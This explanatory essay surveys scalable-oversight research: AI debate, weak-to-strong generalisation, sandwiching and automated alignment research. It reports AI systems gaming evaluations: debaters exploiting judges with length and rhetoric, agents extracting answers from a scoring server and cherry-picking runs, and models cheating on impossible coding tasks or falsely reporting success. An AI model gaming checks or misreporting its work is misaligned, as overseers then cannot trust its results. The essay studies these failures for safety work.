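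Irving and colleagues generalise this using the theory of computation. A judge who can only check finished solutions can supervise problems in NP, such as Sudoku, while a judge of a perfectly played debate can supervise problems in PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

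A company can train a model by having it debate copies of itself, then use the model's answers directly, without holding a debate for each piece of work. People could judge some of the training debates, and a reward model trained on their verdicts could judge the rest.

### Two related proposals

Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in the same year, also splits questions but has no opponent. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, an AI system answers them, and the person combines the answers. The system then trains on the combined answer so it can answer the hard question directly and help with harder ones. The person has to think of the right sub-questions, whereas in a debate Bob looks for the weak point, which helps when there are more possible sub-questions than a person can consider.

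*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) sets out recursive reward modelling, in which people train a model on a task they can evaluate, such as finding errors in code, and use it to help them evaluate a harder task. The model they train on the harder task then helps them evaluate the next one. McAleese and colleagues describe CriticGPT as only the first step of this process.

### Judges who share a mistake

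All three methods still rely on human judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), a later theoretical paper, explicitly treats human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers that the procedure uses but cannot check. It measures the human input needed for training by the number of times the judge has to consult people. Debate reduces that number, but each remaining human judgement matters more.

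Random mistakes by the judge are not a serious problem. Suppose the statistician is right about the last claim 82% of the time, the accuracy estimated earlier for GDPval's graders. Alice then wins 82% of debates if she is honest and 18% if she lies. Honesty is still the better strategy, and would be for any accuracy above one half.

Mistakes that judges make consistently are much more dangerous. Suppose they always misjudge a particular 1% of final claims, perhaps because those claims are true but sound implausible. In a random sample, this would make about one verdict in a hundred wrong. But a sound plan with 1,000 final claims has about ten such claims, and a dishonest Bob who knows the judges' habits can steer every debate to one of them. He does this with the same power to choose where the judge looks that an honest Bob uses to find the one false claim.

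Alice can argue further, for example by splitting the disputed claim again or pointing to evidence the judge has overlooked. Irving and colleagues say a debate should end only when neither side expects to change the judge's mind. Further argument corrects judges who lack information, but not those who are sure of something false.

Experts sometimes cannot tell which of two options will work better. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), fifteen experts in web design predicted which version of a page had done better in a real test with visitors. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and a majority vote was right on 24 of 50 pages. Yet they agreed with one another well beyond chance (a kappa of 0.53). If a debate over a marketing plan came down to a question like this, the company should run the test instead of asking the experts.

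### Sub-claims that stay fuzzy

Splitting a fuzzy question does not always produce crisp ones. In a debate over the trial's endpoint, Alice and Bob can trace the factual question of how well twelve-week blood pressure predicts strokes back to the records of earlier trials. But no record can settle how to trade off speed against certainty, however many times they divide that question. The split is still useful because it separates the question the statistician can judge from the one that is not hers to decide.

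Many fuzzy judgements depend on weighing several pieces of weak evidence together. A debate that follows a single line of argument can miss their combined weight, since each piece may look unconvincing alone. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater should state how confident they are in each point, so that the opponent wins by showing that this confidence is overstated, not by showing that the point is uncertain. They also want the judge to reward a debater who argues successfully that a question can't be settled. But they concede that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

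### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate also works only if honesty is a winning strategy, and an honest Bob can win only if he can find the flaw in Alice's argument. In 2020, after experiments had run into this problem, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest Alice can break an easy question into sub-claims so difficult that Bob cannot tell which one is false, even if he knows that one must be.

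Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, each of which seems 99.9% likely to be true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

so the conclusion is probably false. But Bob has to name a step, and whichever one he names will almost certainly be true. The judge checks it, finds nothing wrong and declares Alice the winner. An honest Bob would lose nearly every such debate, and training would teach Alice to produce more arguments of this kind.

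Alice and Bob could avoid the problem by never splitting claims and writing out the whole argument instead. Doubly-efficient debate works this way, but it gives up much of the saving. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes Bob and has a single AI system prove its claims to the judge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) also splits claims into parts but gives the debaters different roles. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If she cannot find a wrong estimate, Bob wins.

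In the example with 1,000 steps, Bob can now rate every step 99.9% likely to be true and conclude that the whole argument is only 37% likely to hold. Alice doesn't know which step is false either, so she cannot show that any of his figures is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without much more computing power than she has.

Some correct arguments also fail as a result. If each step were 99.99% likely to be true, the conclusion would be about 90% likely. To settle the debate, a judge would have to tell 99.99% from 99.9%, which no human can do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest Alice only if she has a stable argument, one whose conclusion stays about as likely when the probabilities of its sub-claims change slightly. Suppose a conclusion holds if at least six of ten independent pieces of evidence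 are sound. It is 99.8% likely when each piece is 90% likely to be sound, and still 99.0% likely when each is 85% likely.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious of unstable arguments anyway, because human judgements are imprecise. This is reasonable, but the method can reject true and important claims when nobody can find a stable argument for them. The theorem also describes idealised players. An earlier version defined stability wrongly, which invalidated the main result, and the researchers published a corrected version in July 2026.

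A debate can do harm even when the judge reaches the correct verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater usually has many ways to win, and so can choose which true claims to present, and in what order, to influence the judge on some other matter. In their mathematical model, the effect of each choice can be too small to make the debater lose, but the total effect grows with the number of rounds.

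### Experiments with human judges

In the best-known early success, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had AI debaters read a story that the judges could not see and argue for different answers to a question about it. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The debaters could quote the story, so judges often had something definite to check. Later experiments in which the debaters had no private information gave less consistent results.

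Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological developments that few lay people know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each debater wrote three statements of at most 100 words. The judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question the AI. The table gives some of the results.

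| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate clearly improved people's answers, but their final accuracy was only eight points above the 50% expected from guessing. They started below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. Voting helped more than discussion, which left accuracy roughly unchanged. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the fall for Gemma could not.

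Persuasive style can also influence people who hear both sides. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had two AI debaters accuse different suspects in a detective story, only one of whom was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as technical jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Among 369 judges, the tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

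The researchers kept only tricks that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so an average trick would probably do less. But a debater trained to win would also keep whatever worked. However, the opposing side's text stayed the same in every version, so the opponent could not expose the trick, as a real debater could have done by telling the judge that the jargon added nothing.

### Training with debate

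The models in these experiments had not been trained to win debates in front of these judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did train a model to do this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using mathematics problems and a weaker AI model as the judge. They knew the right answers but did not use them in training. When the judge alone graded the solutions, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising, which is the reward hacking described in the previous section.

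When a critic argued against each solution before the judge decided, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the right answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the right answers. The stability was the larger benefit, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

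But this worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. A word limit also prevents the critic from explaining a complicated flaw, the kind an expert would most need help with.

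*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen, but every method became less successful as that system grew stronger.

### Would experts be better judges?

Lay people judged these debates, so the results provide little direct evidence about a statistician judging a debate over a trial plan. Alice and Bob can also dispute whether ten sub-claims establish the claim above them, and experts should be better at judging this. In the trial plan example, anyone who can read the earlier report can settle the last question, but it takes a statistician to notice that Alice's ten points about enrolment leave out the variation in blood pressure.

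Debaters also have less to offer an expert. Elasky and colleagues (2026, cited by Kenton and colleagues) found that debate between models helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic that helps a lay reader may therefore only distract an expert. Carro and colleagues found some sign that judges who were less confident before the debate gained more from it, though the difference was too small to be conclusive.

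The fairest test would use work that experts can assess given enough time. A company could plant errors in a set of trial plans, then give some statisticians 20 minutes with a debate between AIs and others the usual two hours alone. It should also record how often the AI debaters are right on their own. Otherwise, it could not tell whether the statisticians were judging the plans or just agreeing with the better debater.

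## Work that no expert can assess

A company can test whether AI critics and debates help its statisticians because the statisticians, given enough time, could judge the same trial plans alone. For some work, such as the twenty-year safety prediction for the blood-pressure drug, nobody can provide an unaided judgement for comparison. Experts may be unable to assess work for several reasons, and extra time or reviewers would solve only some of these problems.

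### Too long, too broad, too new or wrongly judged

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. At 200 lines an hour, one reviewer would need 5,000 hours to read it, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Fifty reviewers would need only 100 hours each, which largely solves the problem of length, but they can still miss a flaw if no one person reads all the code involved. If each reads a fiftieth of the program and a flaw depends on two lines in random places, the chance that the same person reads both is 1 in 50.

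Other work needs more specialisms than one person has. Suppose an implanted pump releases the blood-pressure drug, and only patients with a certain gene respond to it. An engineer, a geneticist and a statistician can each check part of the plan. Giving one of them extra time would help only if it were enough to learn the other two fields. The panel is most likely to miss a problem where one member relies on another. For example, the statistician may assume a constant dose because nobody told her that the pump slows down as its battery runs out.

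Some work rests on concepts that nobody has learned, so adding reviewers doesn't help. Experts might be able to assess it later if somebody (or the AI system itself) can teach them the concepts and let them practise on smaller cases. But a company that has to decide this year can't wait for a new branch of pharmacology, and people may not be able to learn the patterns behind the twenty-year prediction at all.

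Experts can also be confidently wrong, as physicists were about the aether. Adding experts then makes the judgement worse, because when each expert is usually wrong, the majority is wrong even more often. More time helps only if it brings new evidence, such as a result that only became known later. This failure is also the hardest to notice, because a false belief that experts share feels to them like knowledge, whereas a reviewer knows when she has not finished reading a program and a geneticist knows that he can't judge pumps.

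### Judging work that experts cannot improve

An expert who can't produce better work than an AI system may still be able to judge it. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), the source of some of the medical rubrics discussed earlier, shows the difference between producing work and judging it. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote a separate rubric for each of 5,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. The rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria in total, and GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets them.

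OpenAI also asked doctors to answer the benchmark's questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors who wrote without help scored lowest, while doctors who edited the answers of models from September 2024 improved them. By April 2025, doctors could no longer improve the answers of the newest models, o3 and GPT-4.1, which scored higher than the doctors did. On a scale from 0 to 1, o3 scored 0.60, compared with 0.32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

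A harder version followed in April 2026. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 on it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. OpenAI wrote the benchmark and tested its own models on it, and doctors don't normally answer patients in the style of a chatbot, so the gap may be weak evidence about clinical care.

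Doctors had nevertheless written the standard by which AI outscored them. This is possible because a doctor can list ten things that a good answer should contain and then leave out three of them when writing one. Experts also marked the answers in the diagnosis trial that Sánchez reviews, without knowing whose work they were reading. They gave GPT-4 a median score of 92%, compared with 74% for physicians with conventional resources.

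The marks given by OpenAI's AI judge are not very precise. *Does the Citation Matter* (2026) repeated OpenAI's check of the judge on 3,000 answers that physicians had also graded, and found an F1 of 0.71, averaged over criteria met and not met. The Decoder reports that the judge agrees with doctors about as well as doctors agree with one another, which suggests that doctors' own verdicts vary a good deal.

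If a model recommended a treatment better than any that doctors know, no HealthBench criterion would reward the recommendation, and one might penalise it. The benchmark can therefore show that models meet doctors' standards better than doctors do, but not that they have gone beyond those standards.

In Go, AI play has probably gone beyond what human experts can assess. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggests that AlphaGo Zero makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. This is not a problem in Go, because the rules determine the winner, but no comparable rules determine whether medical advice is good.

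Once experts cannot improve on a model's answers, a developer gains little from training it to imitate answers that experts write, but can still train it on experts' choices between its own answers. Those choices also stop being useful once experts cannot judge the answers.

### Sandwiching

Researchers would like to practise supervising systems whose work no expert can assess before they depend on them. Cotra proposed a method called sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task that a model does better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then mark the result. For example, people who cannot program might supervise a model that writes code, or people who speak only English might supervise a model that translates from French.

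Bowman and colleagues turned this into a procedure with two loops. In the inner loop, the nonexperts keep adjusting the model, or how they use it, until they believe its work is good. The experts then assess the work. In the outer loop, the researchers change the method of supervision and start again. They want a method that succeeds on the first attempt, because in real use no expert will be there to mark the result.

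In their own, simpler experiment, participants could only chat with the model, and an answer key replaced the experts. One task used specialised exam questions. In the other, participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story of around 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

| Correct answers | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
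| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, vote weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Only ten people took part, and the researchers excluded two because they did better alone than the model did. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which could have taught them when to trust the model. The most worrying result is that when the group's vote was as confident as the scale allowed (99%), it was right on 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the reading questions.

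Without the answer key, nobody would have known about this overconfidence. Sandwiching therefore needs tasks that experts can assess. On these tasks it extends human judgement, because it can show that laypeople using a certain method judge nearly as well as an expert. Anyone who then uses the method on harder tasks has to assume that it still works.

Cotra defends this assumption by arguing that if a method works in many fields, and for people at several levels of ability, there is no particular reason to expect it to fail just as models pass the best humans. This is reasonable for work that is hard to assess only because it is long. The timed reading task imitates that problem well, and the problem stays the same when a text becomes too long for experts as well as laypeople.

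The argument is much weaker for concepts that nobody has learned yet, because no textbook explains them. When a layperson in the experiment lacks a concept, other people have it, and the model was probably trained on a textbook that explains it. Sandwiching also cannot reveal a false belief that the experts share, and it would give a lower score to a method that led laypeople to the truth instead.

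A commenter on Cotra's post doubted that the method would work even on tasks that experts can assess. Business owners who know no law have worked with lawyers for centuries, yet the commenter would expect an owner who also knows the law to get a much better contract. The comparison fits because the lawyer, like the model, has the expertise but lacks a full account of what the client wants. Still, most owners get a usable contract, which may be all a company needs.

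For tasks beyond all experts, Cotra suggests giving the same AI assistance to hedge-fund analysts and to ordinary people, and having each group train a model to pick stocks. If the two models behaved alike, the supervisors' own expertise would have stopped mattering. That would be encouraging, but both groups could inherit the same mistakes from their shared assistants. Cotra also proposes a better check, which is to compare these models with one trained on how the stocks actually performed. Cotra warns against relying on outcomes for much more capable systems, which could tamper with the instruments that measure those outcomes.

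### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied a different possibility, that a capable model trained on flawed human verdicts might learn what the judges were aiming at without learning their mistakes. In place of human judges, they used a small model trained on correct answers. They had it label new examples, then trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers to find its ceiling, the best score it could be expected to reach.

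They call the effect weak-to-strong generalisation, and measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, PGR is 15 / 30 = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes.

A large student model can outperform its only teacher because it has already learned a great deal from its initial training on text. It may already be able to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, or valid arguments from invalid ones, and need the labels only to identify which question to answer. Random mistakes in the labels are hard to learn, so the student reproduces only some of them. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors.

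The results varied widely by task. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This was the most worrying result because RLHF depends on that kind of prediction.

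Adding a training reward for confident answers, even when they contradicted the teacher, helped the student greatly on the language questions. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the PGR rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. However, this means trusting the student over the teacher, which is wise only if the student's confident answers are right.

When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell with further training, as it began to learn the teacher's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment added about 15 points to the PGR on the language questions, but the researchers could find that moment only by using the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from mathematical analysis that the main limits are the quality of the teacher and the student's tendency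 to overfit to the teacher's labels.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge two ways in which their experiment may be easier than the real problem. First, the strong models were trained on many texts by people who could do these tasks well, while nobody has written texts that show superhuman performance. Second, a small model's mistakes may be harder to copy than human ones. Future models will know a great deal about how people think, so a model trained on human verdicts may learn to predict what a human would say. If the experts share a false belief, it would match their labels even where that belief makes the labels wrong.

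Researchers also cannot compute a PGR for work that no expert can assess, because they know neither the ceiling nor the student's true score.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic reported much higher scores on the same kind of problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine parallel copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher and the student were two small open models, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and Qwen3-4B-Base, and the main task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. The agents chose their own ideas, ran their own experiments and shared their findings. A server that held the correct answers returned the PGR of each attempt.

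Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison is uneven, because two people working eight hours a day would put in about 112 hours in seven days, and the researchers adjusted known methods instead of looking for new ones. Even so, a PGR close to 1 means that the student did almost as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

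The agents' methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical solutions and 0.47 on judging code, still twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code.

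The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it was one with a PGR of 0.78, so the trial doesn't show how the best method would do on a large model. The researchers suspect they failed to draw out what Sonnet 4 knew because they asked it only for a one-letter choice, without letting it reason first.

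The agents also tried to game the score. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and had the student choose it, without using the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see which worked, or grouped them by which AI model had written them, since some models were right more often. They also repeated training with many random starting points and kept the run that happened to score best, as the agents in Epoch AI's experiment had done.

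The agents' most inventive trick was to extract answers from the server. An agent submitted its predictions, changed one answer and submitted them again. If the score rose, the new answer was correct. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, but the agents could submit as often as they liked, so even legitimate methods had many chances to score well on the test by luck. The 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents had not developed the method on that task, though the researchers did allow some tuning there.

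The results support the idea that weak labels can sometimes draw out most of a model's knowledge, but they also show how much this depends on the model. One of the agents' methods keeps only the half of the teacher's labels that best fit the student's internal representation of the examples, and others give weight to the student's initial judgements. These methods do not improve the judgement of the human supervisor, whom the teacher represents. They rely on the student having formed the right concept by itself, and the failures on code and on Sonnet 4 suggest that they can fail when it hasn't, or when the researchers can't elicit that concept. The server exposed those failures in this experiment, but nothing would expose them on work that no expert can assess.

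### Experts who only rule answers out

Specialists who don't know the right answer to a question can often still rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that, for questions with a fixed list of possible answers, such judgements are enough to estimate how often an AI system is right.

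Suppose each question has K possible answers, exactly one of which is correct, and a specialist has ruled out one wrong answer. Let A be the system's accuracy.

1. When the system is right, it never picks the ruled-out answer, because that answer is wrong.
2. When the system is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong answers. If the ruled-out answer is equally likely to be any of them, the two coincide with probability 1 / (K − 1).
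3. The system is wrong in a share 1 − A of cases, so the rate r at which it picks a ruled-out answer is (1 − A) / (K − 1).

Rearranging gives

A = 1 − (K − 1) × r

With four possible diagnoses, a system that picks the ruled-out one 5% of the time has an accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 85%. Calculating this doesn't require anyone to know the correct diagnosis in any of the cases.

This method is less precise than using correct answers, because a system that avoids one wrong answer may still have chosen another. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of n correct answers takes (1 + (K − 2) / A) × n verdicts of this kind. In the example, that is about 3.4 times as many. With 16 possible answers (K) and an accuracy of 20% (A), it is 71 times as many.

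The derivation assumes that the ruled-out answer is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. If specialists choose what to rule out, they will tend to reject absurd answers, which the system also avoids. Suppose the system's wrong answer is the ruled-out one a tenth of the time instead of a third. A system with 85% accuracy would then pick a ruled-out answer only 1.5% of the time, and the formula would overestimate its accuracy as 95.5%.

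Yin and colleagues avoid this by choosing the specialist at random. Each possible answer belongs to one specialist, who has to say yes or no to it. This works if every specialist always replies and is always right. In practice, a cardiologist may decline to rule on a confusing case, and the confusing cases are probably those the AI system gets wrong. The formula also multiplies the specialists' mistakes. If 1% of the ruled-out answers are in fact correct, the estimate for the same system falls from 85% to about 83%.

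In their experiments, the method worked as the mathematics predicts. On a set of medical exam questions, accuracy estimates from 300 ruled-out answers averaged 92.7%, the same as the accuracy measured with the full answer key. But the researchers generated the ruled-out answers from known correct answers instead of asking specialists, so the experiments did not test whether specialists reply reliably and evenly.

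The method extends human judgement to work that spans several specialisms, because each verdict comes from a person qualified to give it. It does not help with concepts that nobody has learned or with confident but mistaken beliefs, and it needs a complete list of possible answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be given such a list. When a large online service fails, for example, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the fault lies there. A research report or an economic policy has no complete list of possible answers.

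### The twenty-year prediction again

The company with the blood-pressure drug could try each method on the safety prediction, but ruling answers out fits badly. A liver specialist and a kidney specialist could each say whether they expect harm to the organ they specialize in, but neither can exclude a mechanism that nobody has discovered. The drug might also harm both organs or neither.

The idea behind sandwiching is more useful if old records replace the experts. The company could take drugs that regulators approved more than twenty years ago, give the AI system only the data available at the time, and compare its predictions with what happened to patients. If the system were right about all 60 of 60 such drugs, the earlier calculation for random samples would put its error rate for drugs of that kind below about 5%. The company would first have to ensure that the system had not read about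 the outcomes, which is difficult because drugs that turn out to be dangerous attract a lot of publicity.

Weak-to-strong training would use pharmacologists' uncertain judgements about long-term safety as training data and rely on the system to correct them using what it has learned elsewhere. The system might do so, but the company could check this only on the old drugs.

With either approach, the company still has to judge how closely the new drug resembles the old ones. For a slight variation on a familiar type of medicine, 60 correct predictions would be substantial evidence. For a drug that works by a new mechanism, the company would mostly be hoping that the system's skill carries over, and it should keep the long-term monitoring that the plan would omit.

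## AI systems that do alignment research

If a company's twenty-year prediction about a blood-pressure drug is wrong, the company can find out through monitoring and withdraw the drug. The developer of a very capable AI system may not be able to correct a mistake about whether the system is safe. Human researchers are also few and slow compared with the AI systems they study. Several developers therefore want AI systems to do much of the research on making AI safe, with human experts judging the results.

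### The case for trusting a researcher you can read

Leike set out an optimistic version of this plan in January 2026, in *Alignment is not solved*. The argument has four steps:

1. Aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, may be extremely difficult, but people do not have to do it directly.
2. They only need to build an AI system that is as good at alignment research as they are, and that they trust to do it well.
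3. They can check that system's work, because it works at their own level and in their own field.
4. If people could work out how to align a superintelligence, a system as good as they are could do it too.

The plan uses expert judgement where it should be strongest, and leaves the harder problem to an automated researcher that has earned the experts' trust. Leike thought such a researcher was close. By the end of 2025, Claude was writing almost all of the research code at Anthropic and reading most of the test transcripts. It had also passed the alignment team's interview on research ideas. In an informal poll, the team's managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff rather than lose their AI tools.

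The third step is less secure than it looks, because an expert may understand every sentence of a paper and still miss its flaw, as reviewers often did in the experiments with planted errors. It also cannot fully support the fourth step, in which the system goes on to work that people cannot check and they would have to rely on the system's record with easier problems.

Leike admits that nobody knows how to evaluate research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. A developer could compensate by letting AI systems try many ideas, keeping the interesting findings and having the systems replicate them several times. Replication catches lucky results, but systems that misunderstand what an experiment shows will probably misunderstand it again when they repeat it.

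### Errors that get past the reviewers

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argued in May 2026 that this kind of plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment. They worry about honest errors, and assume that the AI systems doing the research are not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal.

In one proposed plan, each generation of AI systems helps study the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer puts the new system to work, including on assessing its successor. A mistake in one assessment can therefore affect all the later ones.

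Bowkis and colleagues argue that whether a system would cause a catastrophe is "unsafe to verify", in the sense described earlier. Researchers therefore use stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about that system. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement on such questions is often systematically wrong.

AI systems that learn research from human verdicts also learn the reviewers' mistakes, and selecting for approval favours errors that reviewers do not notice. Some errors may also be unlike any that people make. For example, an AI system doing research might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. A careful reviewer would spot that file name, but models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, and few reviewers would think to look for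 a leak of that kind.

The amount of alignment research that AI systems produce makes expert judgement less reliable, because reviewers under pressure miss more. Measures that AI systems invent themselves also weaken it, since a flaw in a measure will affect every study that uses it. Eventually the research may depend on concepts that people cannot follow at all.

In most sciences, later results would expose many of these mistakes. In alignment, the result that exposes a mistake could be the catastrophe itself.

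Bowkis and colleagues support the argument with tests on coding tasks that have no solution. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of them by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. These tests show that models produce misleading work, but not that reviewers miss it, because the testers knew the tasks were impossible. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They predict, with good reason, that AI research will contain more undetected errors than human research, but they do not measure this.

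### Ten clean studies

An assessment can also go wrong even when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how AI models behave. If that theory is wrong, it could undermine the evidence from all ten.

Suppose that before any research, the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each study certainly comes out clean if the system is safe, and comes out clean half the time if it is not. All ten come out clean. If the studies are independent, an unsafe system had only a (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024 chance of passing them all, so the probability that the system is unsafe is

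(1/1,024) / (1 + 1/1,024) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case all ten studies would come out clean whatever the system was like. An unsafe system then passes them all with probability

0.1 + 0.9 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.101

and the probability that the system is unsafe becomes

0.101 / (1 + 0.101) ≈ 9%

This is more than 90 times the first answer, although the studies are the same. More research of the same kind would hardly help, as the table shows. Each row starts from the ten clean studies and assumes that any new study also comes out clean.

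| Next step | Chance that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|
| None | 9.2% |
| Ten more studies that rely on the same assumption | 9.1% |
| One study that does not rely on it | 4.8% |
| Research that cuts the chance of a false assumption from 10% to 1% | 1.1% |

The answer depends almost entirely on the 10% figure, which no study measured. If the right figure were 30%, the chance that the system is unsafe would be about 23%. Somebody has to estimate the figure, and people who have always worked within a theory are likely to be too confident in that theory.

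Real assessments are harder because the links between studies are partly unknown. AI systems that share training data may make the same mistakes, and so may the people who review their work. The links can also change suddenly. For example, many studies might assume that a system cannot influence its own training, and all of them would fail together if a new system learned to do so.

Debate and the other methods of assisted review do not solve this problem because they suit claims that follow from their parts, whereas a safety assessment combines many uncertain and connected probabilities. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from safety engineering that map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. They also propose that an AI system condense a large body of research into a few new studies for people to check. A second system would try to predict the original conclusions from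 the new studies, and its success would show how much information those studies had kept.

### Leike's replies

Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the May paper, had already raised some of these objections to Leike in the comments on the January essay. Pfau argued that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that this stops working if one model, or a few similar ones, do all the research. Leike agreed that this was a worry, but expected a period in which AI systems do more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results and can instruct the systems to avoid any shared mistakes they notice.

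This answer works well for mistakes that people notice, which probably include most of today's, but it does not help with the ten studies where nothing looks wrong.

Pfau also argued that research involves fuzzy judgements throughout. An AI system that writes the code for an experiment decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and nobody has time to check all these decisions. Leike replied that most of them don't matter much. That is probably true of most individual decisions, but a choice the system makes the same way in every experiment could matter a great deal. Leike conceded that getting better work from models on fuzzy tasks was one of the weakest parts of the plan.

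Leike and Pfau disagree about how long people will be able to follow the work. Leike thinks a human-level automated researcher needs little ability beyond what people can teach it, and that going further is a problem for the automated researcher to solve. Pfau expects AI systems to produce many papers' worth of research in a week and to develop a sense of what is promising that they cannot put into words, as senior scientists do. People would then have to let that sense direct the research or give up much of the extra speed. If Pfau is right, experts may be able to read and judge the work for only a short time.

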